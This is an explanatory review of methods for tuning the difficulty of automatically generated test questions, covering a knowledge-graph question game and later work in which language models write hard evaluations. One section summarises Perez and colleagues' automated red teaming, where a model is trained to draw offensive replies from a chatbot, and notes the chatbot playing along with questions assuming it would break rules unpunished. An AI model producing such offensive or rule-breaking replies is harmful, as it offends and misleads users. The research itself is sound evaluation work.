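Li, Zou and colleagues tried three ways of adjusting difficulty. The simplest method changes the questions by fixed rules. If accuracy is too high, the program raises the difficulty of the questions the model answered correctly and leaves the rest unchanged. If accuracy is too low, it lowers the difficulty of the questions the model got wrong.

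It has three features to adjust, and the question about Curie's birthplace shows what each one does:

- Answer-related information is how much the subgraph reveals about the missing node. Without the fact that the place is in Poland, the model has to know where Curie was born. Paris also becomes more tempting, because she worked there.
- The number of candidates affects the chance of a lucky guess. Going from four candidates to eight halves it, from 25 to 12.5 percent.
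- The closeness of the wrong candidates is how much they resemble the answer. With Oslo and Lima on the list, the fact about Poland is enough to find Warsaw. If Kraków replaces Oslo, the model also needs the fact about Curie.

Suppose the model answers 640 of 1,000 questions correctly. The rule makes those 640 harder and leaves the other 360 unchanged. If the model still fails all 360, it must solve 500 to 520 of the harder questions, or 78 to 81 percent, to land in the band. A slightly larger increase in difficulty will push accuracy below the band. If the model solved only 75 percent, for example, it would get 480 right, or 48 percent overall, and the rule would then make the 520 missed questions easier. If the model then solved 6 percent of those and still got the 480 right, accuracy would be 51.1 percent. These figures leave out the effect of retraining, which the tester can't predict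 exactly.

Under this rule, the 360 early failures stay in the set unchanged as long as accuracy is too high. Some of them may be impossible because the graph contains an error. The program then has to reach 50 percent accuracy with a mixture of impossible questions and fairly easy ones. Hardening only the questions that the model can answer is still sensible, since making a failed question harder would not lower the score. But a faulty question can stay in the set for many rounds without being checked.

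Hardening can also create faults. Suppose the list of candidates includes both Warsaw and Kraków, and the program removes the fact about Curie. The question is now

- ___, located in, Poland

and two of the candidates are correct. The key still accepts only Warsaw, so the model will fail the question more often and the program will count it as successfully hardened.

One clear advantage of the rules is that a tester can see what caused a change. If the model finds Warsaw among Paris, Oslo and Lima but fails when Kraków replaces Oslo, the extra difficulty probably comes from Kraków. This resembles Gao and colleagues' test, which kept the sentence and answer fixed and reversed the difficulty label. The comparison works best if the program changes one feature at a time and tries both versions on the same model before retraining.

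### Tuning with a naive Bayes classifier

With a rule, someone has to decide in advance which changes make a question harder. The second method instead learns which questions are hard for the model from its answers. It stores 80,000 questions and uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that sorts items into classes, to predict which ones the answering model will get right. The question writer then uses those predictions to select the next set of stored questions, without changing any of them.

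The classifier starts with the share of questions that the model answered correctly, and then takes account of each feature of the question. For features f₁, f₂ and f₃, it calculates two products:

R = P(right) × P(f₁ | right) × P(f₂ | right) × P(f₃ | right)

W = P(wrong) × P(f₁ | wrong) × P(f₂ | wrong) × P(f₃ | wrong)

P(f₁ | right) is the share of correctly answered questions that have feature f₁. The predicted chance of failure is W / (R + W).

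Here is an invented example with two features. The model answered 64 percent of the last set correctly, so P(right) is 0.64 and P(wrong) is 0.36. Of the questions it got right, 30 percent had four candidates and the rest had fewer. Of those it got wrong, 70 percent had four. A wrong candidate close to the answer appeared in 25 percent of the questions it got right and 60 percent of those it got wrong. For a question with four candidates and a close wrong one,

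R = 0.64 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.048

W = 0.36 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.151

and the predicted chance of failure is 0.151 / 0.199, or 76 percent. The same sums for the other kinds of question give the following results.

| Candidates | Close wrong candidate | R | W | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | 0.048 | 0.151 | 76% |
| Four | No | 0.144 | 0.101 | 41% |
| Fewer | Yes | 0.112 | 0.065 | 37% |
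| Fewer | No | 0.336 | 0.043 | 11% |

Only the first kind is more likely to fail than succeed, so the classifier predicts "wrong" for it and "right" for the other three. Neither feature alone is enough to change the prediction.

#### Why the predictions miss the target

A question is "predicted right" if the model is more likely to answer it correctly than not, so a set's accuracy can differ from its share of predicted-right questions. To aim for the middle of the band, the question writer might fill the next set with 51 percent predicted-right questions and 49 percent predicted-wrong ones. In the example, if the table's probabilities were accurate and the writer drew from each group at random, the model would solve 74 percent of the predicted-right questions and 24 percent of the predicted-wrong ones. Its overall accuracy would then be 49.5 percent, just below the band, compared with 51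 percent if every prediction came true.

The model has also been training since the classifier made its counts. Suppose it now solves 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Then

accuracy = 0.51 × 0.80 + 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.555

and the model scores 55.5 percent, well above the band. The question writer can correct for this if it measures the two solve rates. It would need a share x of predicted-right questions such that 0.80x + 0.30(1 − x) = 0.51, which gives x = 0.42. After the next round of training the rates will have moved again, though probably by less if the model has begun to level off.

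A more accurate classifier would make the mixture easier to control but could also make the test worse. If the model solved every predicted-right question and none of the predicted-wrong ones, accuracy would be exactly 51 percent, but the tester would learn almost nothing about the model's ability. With solve rates of 80 and 30 percent and the corrected 42 percent share, the questions provide about three-quarters of the maximum information, assuming those within each group are equally hard and equally discriminating. A tester who wants informative questions could instead choose those with a predicted chance of failure near 50 percent, such as the second and third kinds in the table.

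#### The independence assumption

The method is called naive because it multiplies the probabilities of the features as if they were unrelated among the right answers and among the wrong ones. This assumption is doubtful here, because a longer list of candidates gives more chances for one of them to be close to the answer. If, with the same percentages as before, a close wrong candidate appeared only in questions with four candidates, knowing the number of candidates would add nothing once the classifier knew that a close one was present. The correct products would then be 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.160 and 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.216, and the chance of failure would be 57 percent. The naive calculation gives 76 percent because it counts nearly the same evidence twice.

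Naive Bayes can exaggerate the probability of failure and still predict correctly, as long as the probability stays on the correct side of 50 percent. This helps explain why it often works in practice. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) note in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* that models of this kind are known to be simple and robust even when the features are far from independent. Exaggeration does more harm when a question writer uses the probabilities themselves to calculate expected accuracy.

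Small counts can cause a worse error. If none of the 360 failed questions had only two candidates, the estimated probability that a failed question has two candidates is zero. W is then zero for every two-candidate question, and the classifier predicts success with certainty even if the other features suggest failure. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to each count. Stanford NLP's *Probability estimates in theory*, part of an online textbook on search engines, describes a simple form. Adding one half to the count would replace zero with 0.5/361, or about 0.0014, so the other features could still affect the prediction.

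### Tuning by retrieval

The third method treats choosing questions as a search problem. The program builds one query to represent a typical question the model answered correctly and another to represent a typical question it answered wrongly. It then ranks questions by their similarity to each query, as a search engine ranks web pages. This similarity is a weighted combination of two scores, one based on the difficulty features and the other on the entities (the people, places and things) in the question. To make the next set harder, the program picks more questions that resemble the typical wrongly answered one.

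#### Similar features

For the features, the program uses cosine similarity. It writes each question as a list of numbers and measures the angle between two such lists:

cosine = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared items. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

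Cosine ignores scale because it divides by the lengths. Suppose one question has two useful facts, four candidates and a closeness of 0.2, written (2, 4, 0.2), and another is (4, 8, 0.4). Every number has doubled, so the cosine is exactly 1 and the program treats the two questions as identical. Yet the second question has twice as many candidates, closer wrong answers and twice as much useful information. Some of these changes make the question harder and others make it easier, and there is no reason they should cancel out.

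Features with larger values can also outweigh those with smaller values. If the typical failure is (2, 4, 0.9), a question with (2, 4, 0.1) still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it, although its wrong candidates have almost nothing in common with the answer. Putting all the features on a similar scale first would fix this, but the feature lists of a mildly difficult question and an extremely difficult one could still point in the same direction. Measuring the distance between the lists would separate them.

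#### Shared entities

The entity score is meant to favour questions that mention the same entities as earlier failures. If the model often fails questions about Poland, the program can look for more of them. Retrieval is therefore the only one of the three methods that takes a question's topic into account, since the other two adjust or compare only its difficulty features.

However, the formula that Li, Zou and colleagues print for this score does not appear to depend on which entities a question contains, so it would give every question the same score. Adding a constant can't change a ranking, so the method would in effect rank by cosine alone.

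The formula resembles a standard one from search engines, the binary independence model, which shows what was probably intended. The model describes a document by which words it contains and ignores how often they occur. Applied to questions, with entities in place of words, it needs two numbers for each entity: p, the share of failed questions that contain the entity, and u, the share of correctly answered questions that contain it. In the form given by Stanford NLP's *Deriving a ranking function for query terms*, the evidence that a question belongs with the failures is

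(product of p/u over the entities present) × (product of (1 − p)/(1 − u) over the entities absent)

Each entity in the query falls into one product or the other, depending on the question. If both products covered all the entities, every question would get the same result. The textbook simplifies the formula by rearranging it so that one factor really is the same for every document and can be dropped. What remains is a sum over the entities that the question shares with the query:

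score = sum of log [p(1 − u) / (u(1 − p))]

If Warsaw appears in 4 percent of failed questions and 1 percent of correctly answered ones, its weight is log(0.04 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.96)), or about 1.42. Only questions that mention Warsaw gain these 1.42 points. An entity equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

The printed formula may just contain a notation error, and the program may have calculated something sensible. Anyone rebuilding the system should use the standard formula or check the original code.

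#### Adding the two scores

The two similarities are hard to combine because their scales differ. The cosine of two lists of positive numbers lies between 0 and 1, and most questions may fall between 0.9 and 1. The standard entity score has no upper limit, and sharing one informative entity can add 1.42. With equal weights, the entity score would determine almost the whole ranking. Robertson and Zaragoza note that scores like this one preserve the order of the documents but no longer estimate probability, because the derivation drops terms that don't affect the order. The size of a gap between two scores therefore means little by itself. A tester would need to put both scores on a common scale, or try several weights and see which predicts failures best.

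The entity weights are also hard to estimate from a single round. In a graph with tens of thousands of nodes, most entities appear in at most two of 1,000 questions. If the model fails the only question about Oslo, that is very weak evidence that it will fail the next one about Oslo.

Retrieval also makes the same independence assumption as naive Bayes. Stanford NLP's *The Binary Independence Model* describes the search model as identical to a version of the naive Bayes classifier that uses the presence or absence of each word as a feature. Warsaw and Poland often appear together, so a question that mentions both may get credit twice for one weakness. The cosine part does not need this assumption.

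Stanford NLP adds that the search model evaluates each document separately, which is especially harmful when a search returns near-duplicates. A search for questions similar to a typical failure is quite likely to return them. The top 490 results could all be small variations on one question about Polish cities. The program could avoid this by limiting how many selected questions share an entity.

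### Choosing between the methods

The three methods mainly differ in how much someone has to decide by hand, and in whether they can produce new questions.

| Method | What it does with questions | What someone must decide | Independence assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Changes them | How each feature affects difficulty, and how far to change it | None |
| Naive Bayes | Selects from 80,000 stored questions | Which features to count, and how to group their values | Features are independent within the right and the wrong answers |
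| Retrieval | Selects by similarity | How to describe a typical question, and how to weight the two scores | Entities are independent in the standard entity score |

The rules take the most manual work, and their assumptions can be wrong. For example, adding answer-related information to make a question easier might make it harder for a network that handles large subgraphs badly, and nothing in the rule would correct this. Naive Bayes would pick up the pattern, because failures would be more common among questions with more information, but it still needs someone to choose features that matter. Retrieval can find a subject the answering model is weak on even if no one thought to look for it, but it needs much more data to do so reliably.

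Selecting stored questions is in one respect safer than changing them, because the program cannot spoil a question by removing the one fact that made its answer unique. Someone could also check the store, or a sample of it, once and rely on the result in every later round. Changed questions would need a new check after each change.

But a selector can only choose questions already in the store, and as the answering model improves with training, the store may no longer contain enough questions that the model fails. At 1,000 a round, 80,000 questions would last 80 rounds without repeats, but the hard ones could run out much sooner. If only 5 percent of the store were beyond the current model, those 4,000 questions would last about eight rounds at 490 failures each. Reusing them would partly test whether the model had memorised the answers. The rules can keep making questions harder for longer,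 but eventually there are no more facts to remove or close candidates to add.

A combined method would probably work better than any of the three alone. A classifier could find questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly, and rules could change a few of them when there were too few. Someone would then need to check only the changed questions for a second correct answer.

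## What the target-accuracy experiment showed

Before they ran the question game, Li, Zou and colleagues checked whether their three difficulty features make questions harder. *Knowledge Graph Quality Evaluation under Incomplete Information* describes the check on two knowledge graphs about Harry Potter, called α (1,738 facts) and β (2,705 facts). The answering models took 200 questions drawn at random from those used in training.

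Answer-related information mattered as expected. In most questions the models got right, more than 40 percent of the facts mentioned the missing node, and in most of the failures the share was lower. But this compares different questions, which may differ in other ways, such as the total number of facts. Removing a fact from a question and asking it again would have been a cleaner test.

### More candidates, fewer lucky guesses

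For the second feature, the researchers asked the questions with two, three, four and five candidate answers, choosing the wrong ones at random from the graph. Scores fell as the number of candidates grew. They would have fallen somewhat even if the questions were no harder, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more candidates.

A simple correction separates the two effects. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its score p is then k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

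k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With two candidates c is 0.5, so a model that gets 120 of 200 right has k = (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.20.

| Candidates | α correct (of 200) | β correct (of 200) | α corrected | β corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 151 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 104 | 120 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 79 | 95 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 75 | 92 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

For Harry Potter α, the corrected score hardly changes. Its standard error is 0.04 to 0.07, so the small changes are probably due to chance. The raw score fell from 60 to 37.5 percent, but fewer lucky guesses are enough to explain the whole drop. A model that knew 20 percent of the answers throughout would have scored 36 percent with five candidates.

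The longer lists were harder for Harry Potter β even after correcting for guessing. If its corrected score had stayed at 0.51, it would have scored 61 percent with five candidates, but it scored 46 percent. So fewer lucky guesses account for about half of its fall from 75.5 percent, and the other half looks like real difficulty.

Other test makers use the same correction. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, writes it as a penalty that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts 1/(number of options − 1) for a wrong one. For β with five candidates, that gives 92 − 108/4 = 65 points out of 200, which is again 0.325.

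The formula's weak point is the blind guess. A model that can't find the answer may still rule out some candidates and guess among the rest. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026). They pooled the options from several questions about the same passage and asked the model to match each question to its answer. On QuALITY, a test with long passages, five questions shared 20 options. This cut the chance of guessing any one answer from 25 to 5 percent and made every wrong option plausible for some question about the passage. All eleven text models lost accuracy, from 3 points for the strongest to 24 for the weakest.

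They then kept the list at 20 options but replaced the wrong ones with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every text model now scored at least as well as it had with four options. A long list of irrelevant candidates therefore does little to lower the accuracy of a model that can identify the answer. Harry Potter α, whose extra candidates were random names, fits this pattern. Harry Potter β fits it less well, perhaps because a longer random list is more likely to include a name close to the answer.

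### Worse than a coin toss

The third feature, the closeness of the wrong candidates, had the most striking effect. Every question in this check had two candidates, and only the source of the wrong one changed.

| Source of the wrong candidate | α correct (of 200) | β correct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the graph | 120 | 151 |
| The question itself | 88 | 97 |
| Direct neighbours of the question | 77 | 105 |

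Random guessing would get about 100 answers right, with a standard error of about 7. Harry Potter β fell from well above 100 to no better than chance. Harry Potter α scored 77, more than three standard errors below 100. Its model must have been biased towards the related entity, because a model that simply didn't know the answers would still get about half of them right. A second valid answer among the candidates, like Kraków in the earlier example, would explain the score only if the model tended to choose it over the answer in the key.

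One likely reason is that when wrong candidates come from anywhere in the graph, a model can often answer correctly by picking the name that seems to belong with the others in the question. This shortcut doesn't help when both candidates belong there, and it leads to the wrong answer when the wrong candidate seems to belong more. It may account for much of the accuracy of β's model with random candidates.

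This also undermines the target accuracy band. With close wrong candidates, β's model scored 48.5 and 52.5 percent while apparently guessing. A question writer could therefore bring a model into the 50 to 52 percent band just by giving it two-candidate questions it cannot answer. After the guessing correction, a score of 51 percent becomes 0.02 with two candidates, 0.35 with four and 0.39 with five. Anyone who sets a target accuracy should also fix the number of candidates, or set the target on the corrected score.

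### Where the scores landed

The full experiment used four pairs of graphs from OpenKG, a Chinese collection. They covered Harry Potter, Pokemon and two classics of Chinese literature, *Dream of the Red Chamber* (Honglou) and the stories of the Three Kingdoms (Sanguo). After training, each answering model took ten sets of questions from its own graph, one produced by its question writer and nine of similar difficulty sampled by the researchers. If the training had worked as intended, the average scores should all have been close to 51.

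| Pair | Rules | Naive Bayes | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | α 44.7, β 42.4 | α 39.2, β 37.8 | α 31.8, β 32.0 |
| Pokemon | α 40.0, β 41.9 | α 44.7, β 37.3 | α 36.5, β 35.8 |
| Honglou | α 44.0, β 54.9 | α 35.9, β 46.7 | α 31.6, β 46.9 |
| Sanguo | α 54.9, β 57.8 | α 54.7, β 60.6 | α 54.9, β 50.8 |

Only one of the 24 averages, the 50.8 for Sanguo β under retrieval, lies in the band. Seventeen are too low and six are too high. The averages range from 31.6 to 60.6, and the typical miss is almost 10 points. The hand-written rules came closest, with a mean of 47.6, compared with 44.6 for naive Bayes and 40.0 for retrieval.

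There are two likely explanations. Some models may never have entered the band, because training also stops at the round limit. Or the models did enter it, but the nine extra sets were harder than the set they were supposed to match. For Honglou α under retrieval, a final training score of 51 would require the other nine sets to average 29.4, which is a poor match. Li, Zou and colleagues show that each answering model's training error had levelled off by the last round, but this only means the model had stopped improving, which could happen at any accuracy.

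Sampling error is far too small to explain misses of this size. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is only 1.6 points, though a model with a true accuracy of 48 percent would still land in the band by chance in about one round in ten.

Retrieval may well pick related questions, which make the standard error larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. If the same were true of a set chosen by retrieval, the standard error would be 4.7 points. A model with a true accuracy of 51 percent would then land in the band in 17 percent of rounds, and one at 48 percent in 14 percent, so reaching the band would barely help the tester tell the two apart.

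### Who won

In the contest itself, each model answered questions from the other graph's question writer, and scores were again averaged over ten sets. The graph whose model scored higher counted as better.

| Pair | Rules | Naive Bayes | Retrieval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | α 31.8, β 39.0 | α 33.1, β 33.7 | α 29.0, β 22.9 | β |
| Pokemon | α 35.4, β 36.6 | α 38.7, β 34.0 | α 32.3, β 29.9 | α |
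| Honglou | α 42.3, β 35.2 | α 33.4, β 38.2 | α 34.8, β 30.3 | α |
| Sanguo | α 39.7, β 49.7 | α 40.5, β 50.5 | α 30.5, β 48.3 | β |

The winner depends on the tuning method in three of the four pairs. Harry Potter β, for example, wins by 7.2 points under the rules and loses by 6.1 under retrieval. Li, Zou and colleagues judge each pair by which graph won under at least two of the three methods. Barring ties, one graph will always do so, even if the scores are pure noise. If every contest were a coin toss, all three methods would agree on one pair in four on average. Here they agreed on one of the four, Sanguo. That pair also has the largest gaps, 10 to 18 points, so its result is probably not just luck.

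Missing the target also affects the contest, because questions that are too easy raise the opponent's score. Under the rules, Honglou β's model scored 54.9 on its own questions, above the band, while Honglou α's model scored 44.0, below it. Correct tuning would have made β's questions harder for α and α's questions easier for β. Both changes would have reduced α's 7.1-point winning margin, and they might have reversed the result.

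### What happens when the experiment is repeated

If each of the ten question sets had 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of the average score would be about half a point. That figure reflects only the variation from the choice of questions, because the same trained model answered all ten sets. Retraining the models might give quite different scores.

Another experiment tested whether a graph wins simply by being bigger. The researchers removed facts at random from Harry Potter β and ran the contest again under the rules, ten times for each number of facts. The table gives the average of the ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

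| Facts removed from β | β's score | α's score | β's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40.2 (21.6) | 37.1 (28.4) | 3.1 |
| 600 | 50.4 (27.1) | 47.4 (30.1) | 3.0 |
| 900 | 33.5 (23.6) | 32.6 (23.7) | 0.9 |
| 1,200 | 32.5 (12.2) | 31.1 (8.5) | 1.4 |
| 1,500 | 26.6 (25.3) | 28.5 (10.6) | −1.9 |

With 1,200 facts removed, β was smaller than α but still scored 1.4 points higher. Li, Zou and colleagues conclude that size alone does not decide quality. That may well be true, but such a small lead is weak support for it. Dividing each standard deviation by √10 gives standard errors of 3.9 and 2.7 for the two averages, so the standard error of the lead is √(3.9² + 2.7²), or 4.7 points, if the two scores vary independently. In the other rows it is between 8 and 13 points. Each of the five leads is less than half its standard error. Harry Potter β also scored higher after losing 600 facts than with its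 graph intact (50.4 against 39.0), which is hard to explain except as noise.

Removing different facts each time also adds some variation, so retraining on a complete graph would probably give steadier results. But even the smallest standard deviations in the table, 8.5 and 10.6, are larger than Harry Potter β's 7.2-point lead under the rules in the main contest. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test scores, warns that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise on a test of a few thousand questions. The noise can be many times larger when the test maker and the test-taker both come from a training run. The simplest remedy is to train every pair several times from different starting points and report the spread.

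### The case for the method

Li, Zou and colleagues defend their verdicts by comparing them with existing measures of graph quality. Eight are simple, such as the number of downloads, the number of facts and the variety of relations. The ninth, which they trust more, is the share of a graph's facts that a neural network classifies as trustworthy. It matches their verdicts on every pair except Pokemon, where it ranks β higher, while the game and all eight simple measures rank α higher.

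Agreement on three of four pairs is weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least as well 31 percent of the time. On Pokemon, the two kinds of measure disagree, so either verdict would have matched one of them. The winners under the rules method match the trust measure on all four pairs, while those under naive Bayes and retrieval match it on two each. The rules method also came closest to the target accuracy, so better calibration may produce better verdicts. That is only a guess worth testing, because there are just four pairs and the Pokemon lead is only 1.2 points.

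They also argue that the game protects privacy, because the two sides exchange only encoded questions, answers and some supporting models. This is an advantage for an owner who cannot publish the data. But each question is made from a piece of the graph, and Sanguo α contains only 153 facts, so 1,000 questions could cover most of them. None of the experiments measures how much of a graph the other side could reconstruct from what it receives.

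The most consistent results come from a side experiment. An answering model can lose the main contest simply because its graph lacks the facts the other side asks about. To remove this handicap, the researchers questioned both models in a pair only on facts that both graphs contain.

| Pair | Rules | Naive Bayes | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | α 32.4, β 37.4 | α 32.8, β 36.9 | α 36.8, β 37.9 |
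| Pokemon | α 35.4, β 33.5 | α 34.1, β 32.5 | α 35.0, β 32.2 |
| Honglou | α 36.7, β 39.8 | α 27.9, β 40.2 | α 28.5, β 40.8 |
| Sanguo | α 40.2, β 54.6 | α 44.1, β 51.1 | α 45.6, β 58.8 |

The winner in each of the four pairs is now the same under all three tuning methods. If coin tosses decided the winners, that would happen about once in 256 tries. Three of the winners match the main verdicts. The exception is Honglou β, which wins by up to 12 points, even though Honglou α won the main contest and did better on the trust measure. Li, Zou and colleagues reply that shared facts alone can't settle the matter, because a good graph may also help a model answer questions that go beyond the graph's contents. That is reasonable, but an ability that appears or disappears with the tuning method is hard to attribute to the graph.

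Questioning both models on the same material also allows a more precise comparison. Miller recommends subtracting the two models' results question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models and the subtraction cancels that shared difficulty. If the results have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, this halves the variance of the difference. The method doesn't work for the main contest, where each side answers different questions. But the shared test requires someone to compare the two graphs to find the facts they have in common. Unless the owners can do that without revealing the rest, they lose the privacy the game was meant to protect.

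## Language models that search for another model's failures, 2022–2026

The question writer in the knowledge-graph game could ask only about facts in a graph. A language model can ask about any subject in ordinary English, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list. But its questions don't come with a correct answer, which the removed node provided in the game. If the question writer supplies the answers from its own knowledge, the test is limited to questions that the question writer can answer.

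### A chatbot and its questioner

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, looked for offensive replies rather than wrong answers, so they did not need an answer key. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive.

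The simplest method was to have Gopher continue a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" until it had produced half a million different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent. In one follow-up, the researchers put five earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In another, they trained Gopher further on those 18,444 questions alone. The strongest method was reinforcement learning, in which the question writer receives a score for each question and learns to write questions that score well. Here the score rose with the judged offensiveness of the reply, whereas many later question writers score highest for questions with a middling solve rate.

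To keep the writer from collapsing onto one successful question, as a GAN's generator can, the researchers trained it to minimise a mixture of two quantities:

loss = α × (distance from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

The distance measures how far the question-writing model's word probabilities have moved since training began. A lower α gives the score more weight. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied as a set written by paid human attackers and succeeded about as often. At α = 0.3, more than 40 percent of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". A typical one asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

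So the failure rate rose elevenfold largely because the question-writing model repeatedly targeted one weakness. The researchers learned more from the more varied questions produced with the plain prompt. They sorted the 18,444 failures into 100 groups by wording, and some groups had an obvious common cause. For example, the chatbot tended to play along with questions that assumed it would like to break rules unpunished. One offensive joke in its replies appeared 546 times in its training text, so its makers could remove the joke before training the next version. Perez and colleagues tested only one chatbot, so it is unclear how many of these failures other models share.

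### Searching over topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, gave the search a richer goal than failure. They expressed what they wanted from a test as numbers, calculated for a set of questions on one topic:

- Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean.
- Novelty is 1 minus a rank correlation. The program predicts each model's accuracy from its results on existing tests, then compares the predicted order of the models with the actual one.
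- Importance is a condition that the topic must meet. For factual subjects, its Wikipedia article needs at least 500,000 views.

Among the topics that pass the last condition, the program looks for the highest value of

score = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

If three models score 60, 50 and 40 percent, difficulty is 0.4 and separation is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or 0.067. With a novelty of 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.4 + (10 × 0.067) = 1.37. The factor of 10 puts separation on a similar scale to the other two. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a later system for building safety, security and privacy tests, gives separation the largest weight because questions that distinguish between models are the most informative.

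Rewarding novelty is risky. If a question set had random answer keys, models would rank in an unusual order and even the best would score poorly, so the set would rate high on both novelty and difficulty. It would rate poorly only on separation.

The search works like this:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, the question writer, proposes five topics within a subject such as history. From the second round on, its prompt lists the earlier topics with an answering model's accuracy on each, and asks for topics on which accuracy will be low.
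2. The program drops the topics that fail the importance condition.
3. For each remaining topic, the question writer receives the relevant Wikipedia articles and writes 50 questions with answers.
4. The answering model takes the questions without the articles, and the program adds its accuracy to the list.
5. After eight rounds, the program calculates the full score for every topic, using 17 models, and picks the best.
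6. The question writer produces a new set of 300 to 500 questions on the winning topic.

The new questions in the last step matter, because a topic can win on 50 questions partly by luck. A run costs about $15.

Questions on the chosen topics were much harder than MMLU questions in the same subjects. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 53 percent in history (93 on MMLU), 62 in economics (85) and 50 in science (69). No model scored above 67 percent in any of the three subjects, even though the search loop had tried its questions on only three fairly weak models. The topics were therefore hard for models in general, but these averages do not show whether the models failed the same questions.

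The list of past accuracies helped the search. In science, the best model got 48 percent of the questions wrong when the search used the list and 14 percent when it did not.

#### Do the discovered gaps hold up?

Li and colleagues looked for gaps in particular models that ordinary tests had missed. The clearest candidate was the unexpectedly poor performance of Google's Gemini Pro on Fordism (the economics of mass production), secret societies and the Permian extinction. To check that the topics were responsible, rather than a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo's questions, they paid crowdworkers to write questions on the same topics using Wikipedia. The table shows Gemini Pro's rank among the 17 models.

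| Topic | Existing tests of the subject | AutoBencher's questions | Crowdworkers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordism | 6th | 15th | 15th |
| Secret societies | 6th | 16th | 8th |
| Permian extinction | 7th | 14th | 5th |

Li and colleagues conclude that the failures do not depend on who writes the questions, because the crowdworkers' sets also produced unusual rankings. Gemini Pro's ranks support this for Fordism but not for the other two topics. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to first on AutoBencher's Fordism questions but ranked only seventh on the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers wrote only about 50 questions per topic, so chance could account for some of these differences. Still, a tester who finds a gap this way should confirm it with questions from another source before reporting it.

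The comparison also shows that the topic made the test harder, though GPT-4 Turbo's choice of what to ask about it apparently mattered more. In economics, the best model got 6 percent of MMLU's questions wrong, 13 percent of the crowdworkers' questions on Fordism, and 32 percent of AutoBencher's.

### Writers with the book open

AutoBencher's question writer could produce these questions because it had access to the articles. One question asks how far a ratio of carbon isotopes fell below normal around the Permian extinction. The question writer only has to find the figure in the article (2.0 to 2.5 percent) and write a question about it, while the answering model must have memorised it. The article also provides the correct answer, so GPT-4 Turbo can mark a response by comparing it with the text, even if it could not have supplied the figure unaided.

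The same method works wherever the question writer has a tool that the answering model lacks. For mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a short program along with each problem, and the program's output became the answer key. The answering models had to solve the problems without running code.

When Li and colleagues took the articles away, GPT-4 Turbo could write questions only from what it had learned in training, which the strongest other models had also learned. The difficulty of the economics questions fell from 0.32 to zero. The best models answered every question correctly, and the median model scored 95 percent.

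However, such a test mainly measures how much a model has memorised, and a model that could look up the article would have little trouble with the carbon question. Crowdworkers rated 67 percent of AutoBencher's economics questions as at least medium importance, compared with 58 percent of MMLU's, but also rated 10 percent as having no importance, compared with 2 percent of MMLU's. About 5 percent of the answer keys were wrong, rising to 7 percent in history and science. Since the best models failed about half of the questions in those two subjects, wrong keys explain at most one failure in seven.

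*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses textbook chapters to generate questions that need more than recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro is given a chapter, plans a chain of steps that each apply a concept from it, and then writes a question whose answer is the result of the last step. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. In random samples, experts found wrong answer keys for 3 percent of the machine-learning questions and none of the finance questions. Because every question belongs to a chapter, a tester can see which chapters a model has trouble with. The difficulty setting was less useful, because questions at the easy and medium levels were nearly all straightforward, and Islam and colleagues kept only the hard ones.

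### Hard problems from easy parts

Even without a source text, a model can write problems that it can't solve. If it writes a complicated problem and then solves it to get the answer key, the problem is one it can already solve. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) avoided this limit in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* with CHASE, a method that builds a hard problem out of easy ones.

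For school mathematics, the program starts with a problem whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. The question writer, GPT-4o-mini, takes this answer as given and adds a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack and the solver must find how many she has, which is 12. The program then joins the two texts and removes the first question, so the combined problem no longer states that Jack has 4 pens. Jill's 12 pens can become the hidden starting point for another continuation, up to a total of eight links. Two other models solve each new link separately, and the program discards the link if either answer differs from the answer key.

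Each link is as easy as an ordinary school problem, so the models can check it reliably. The whole chain is harder because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each link right 94 percent of the time would get all the links in a four-link chain right about 78 percent of the time (0.94⁴), if its mistakes are independent.

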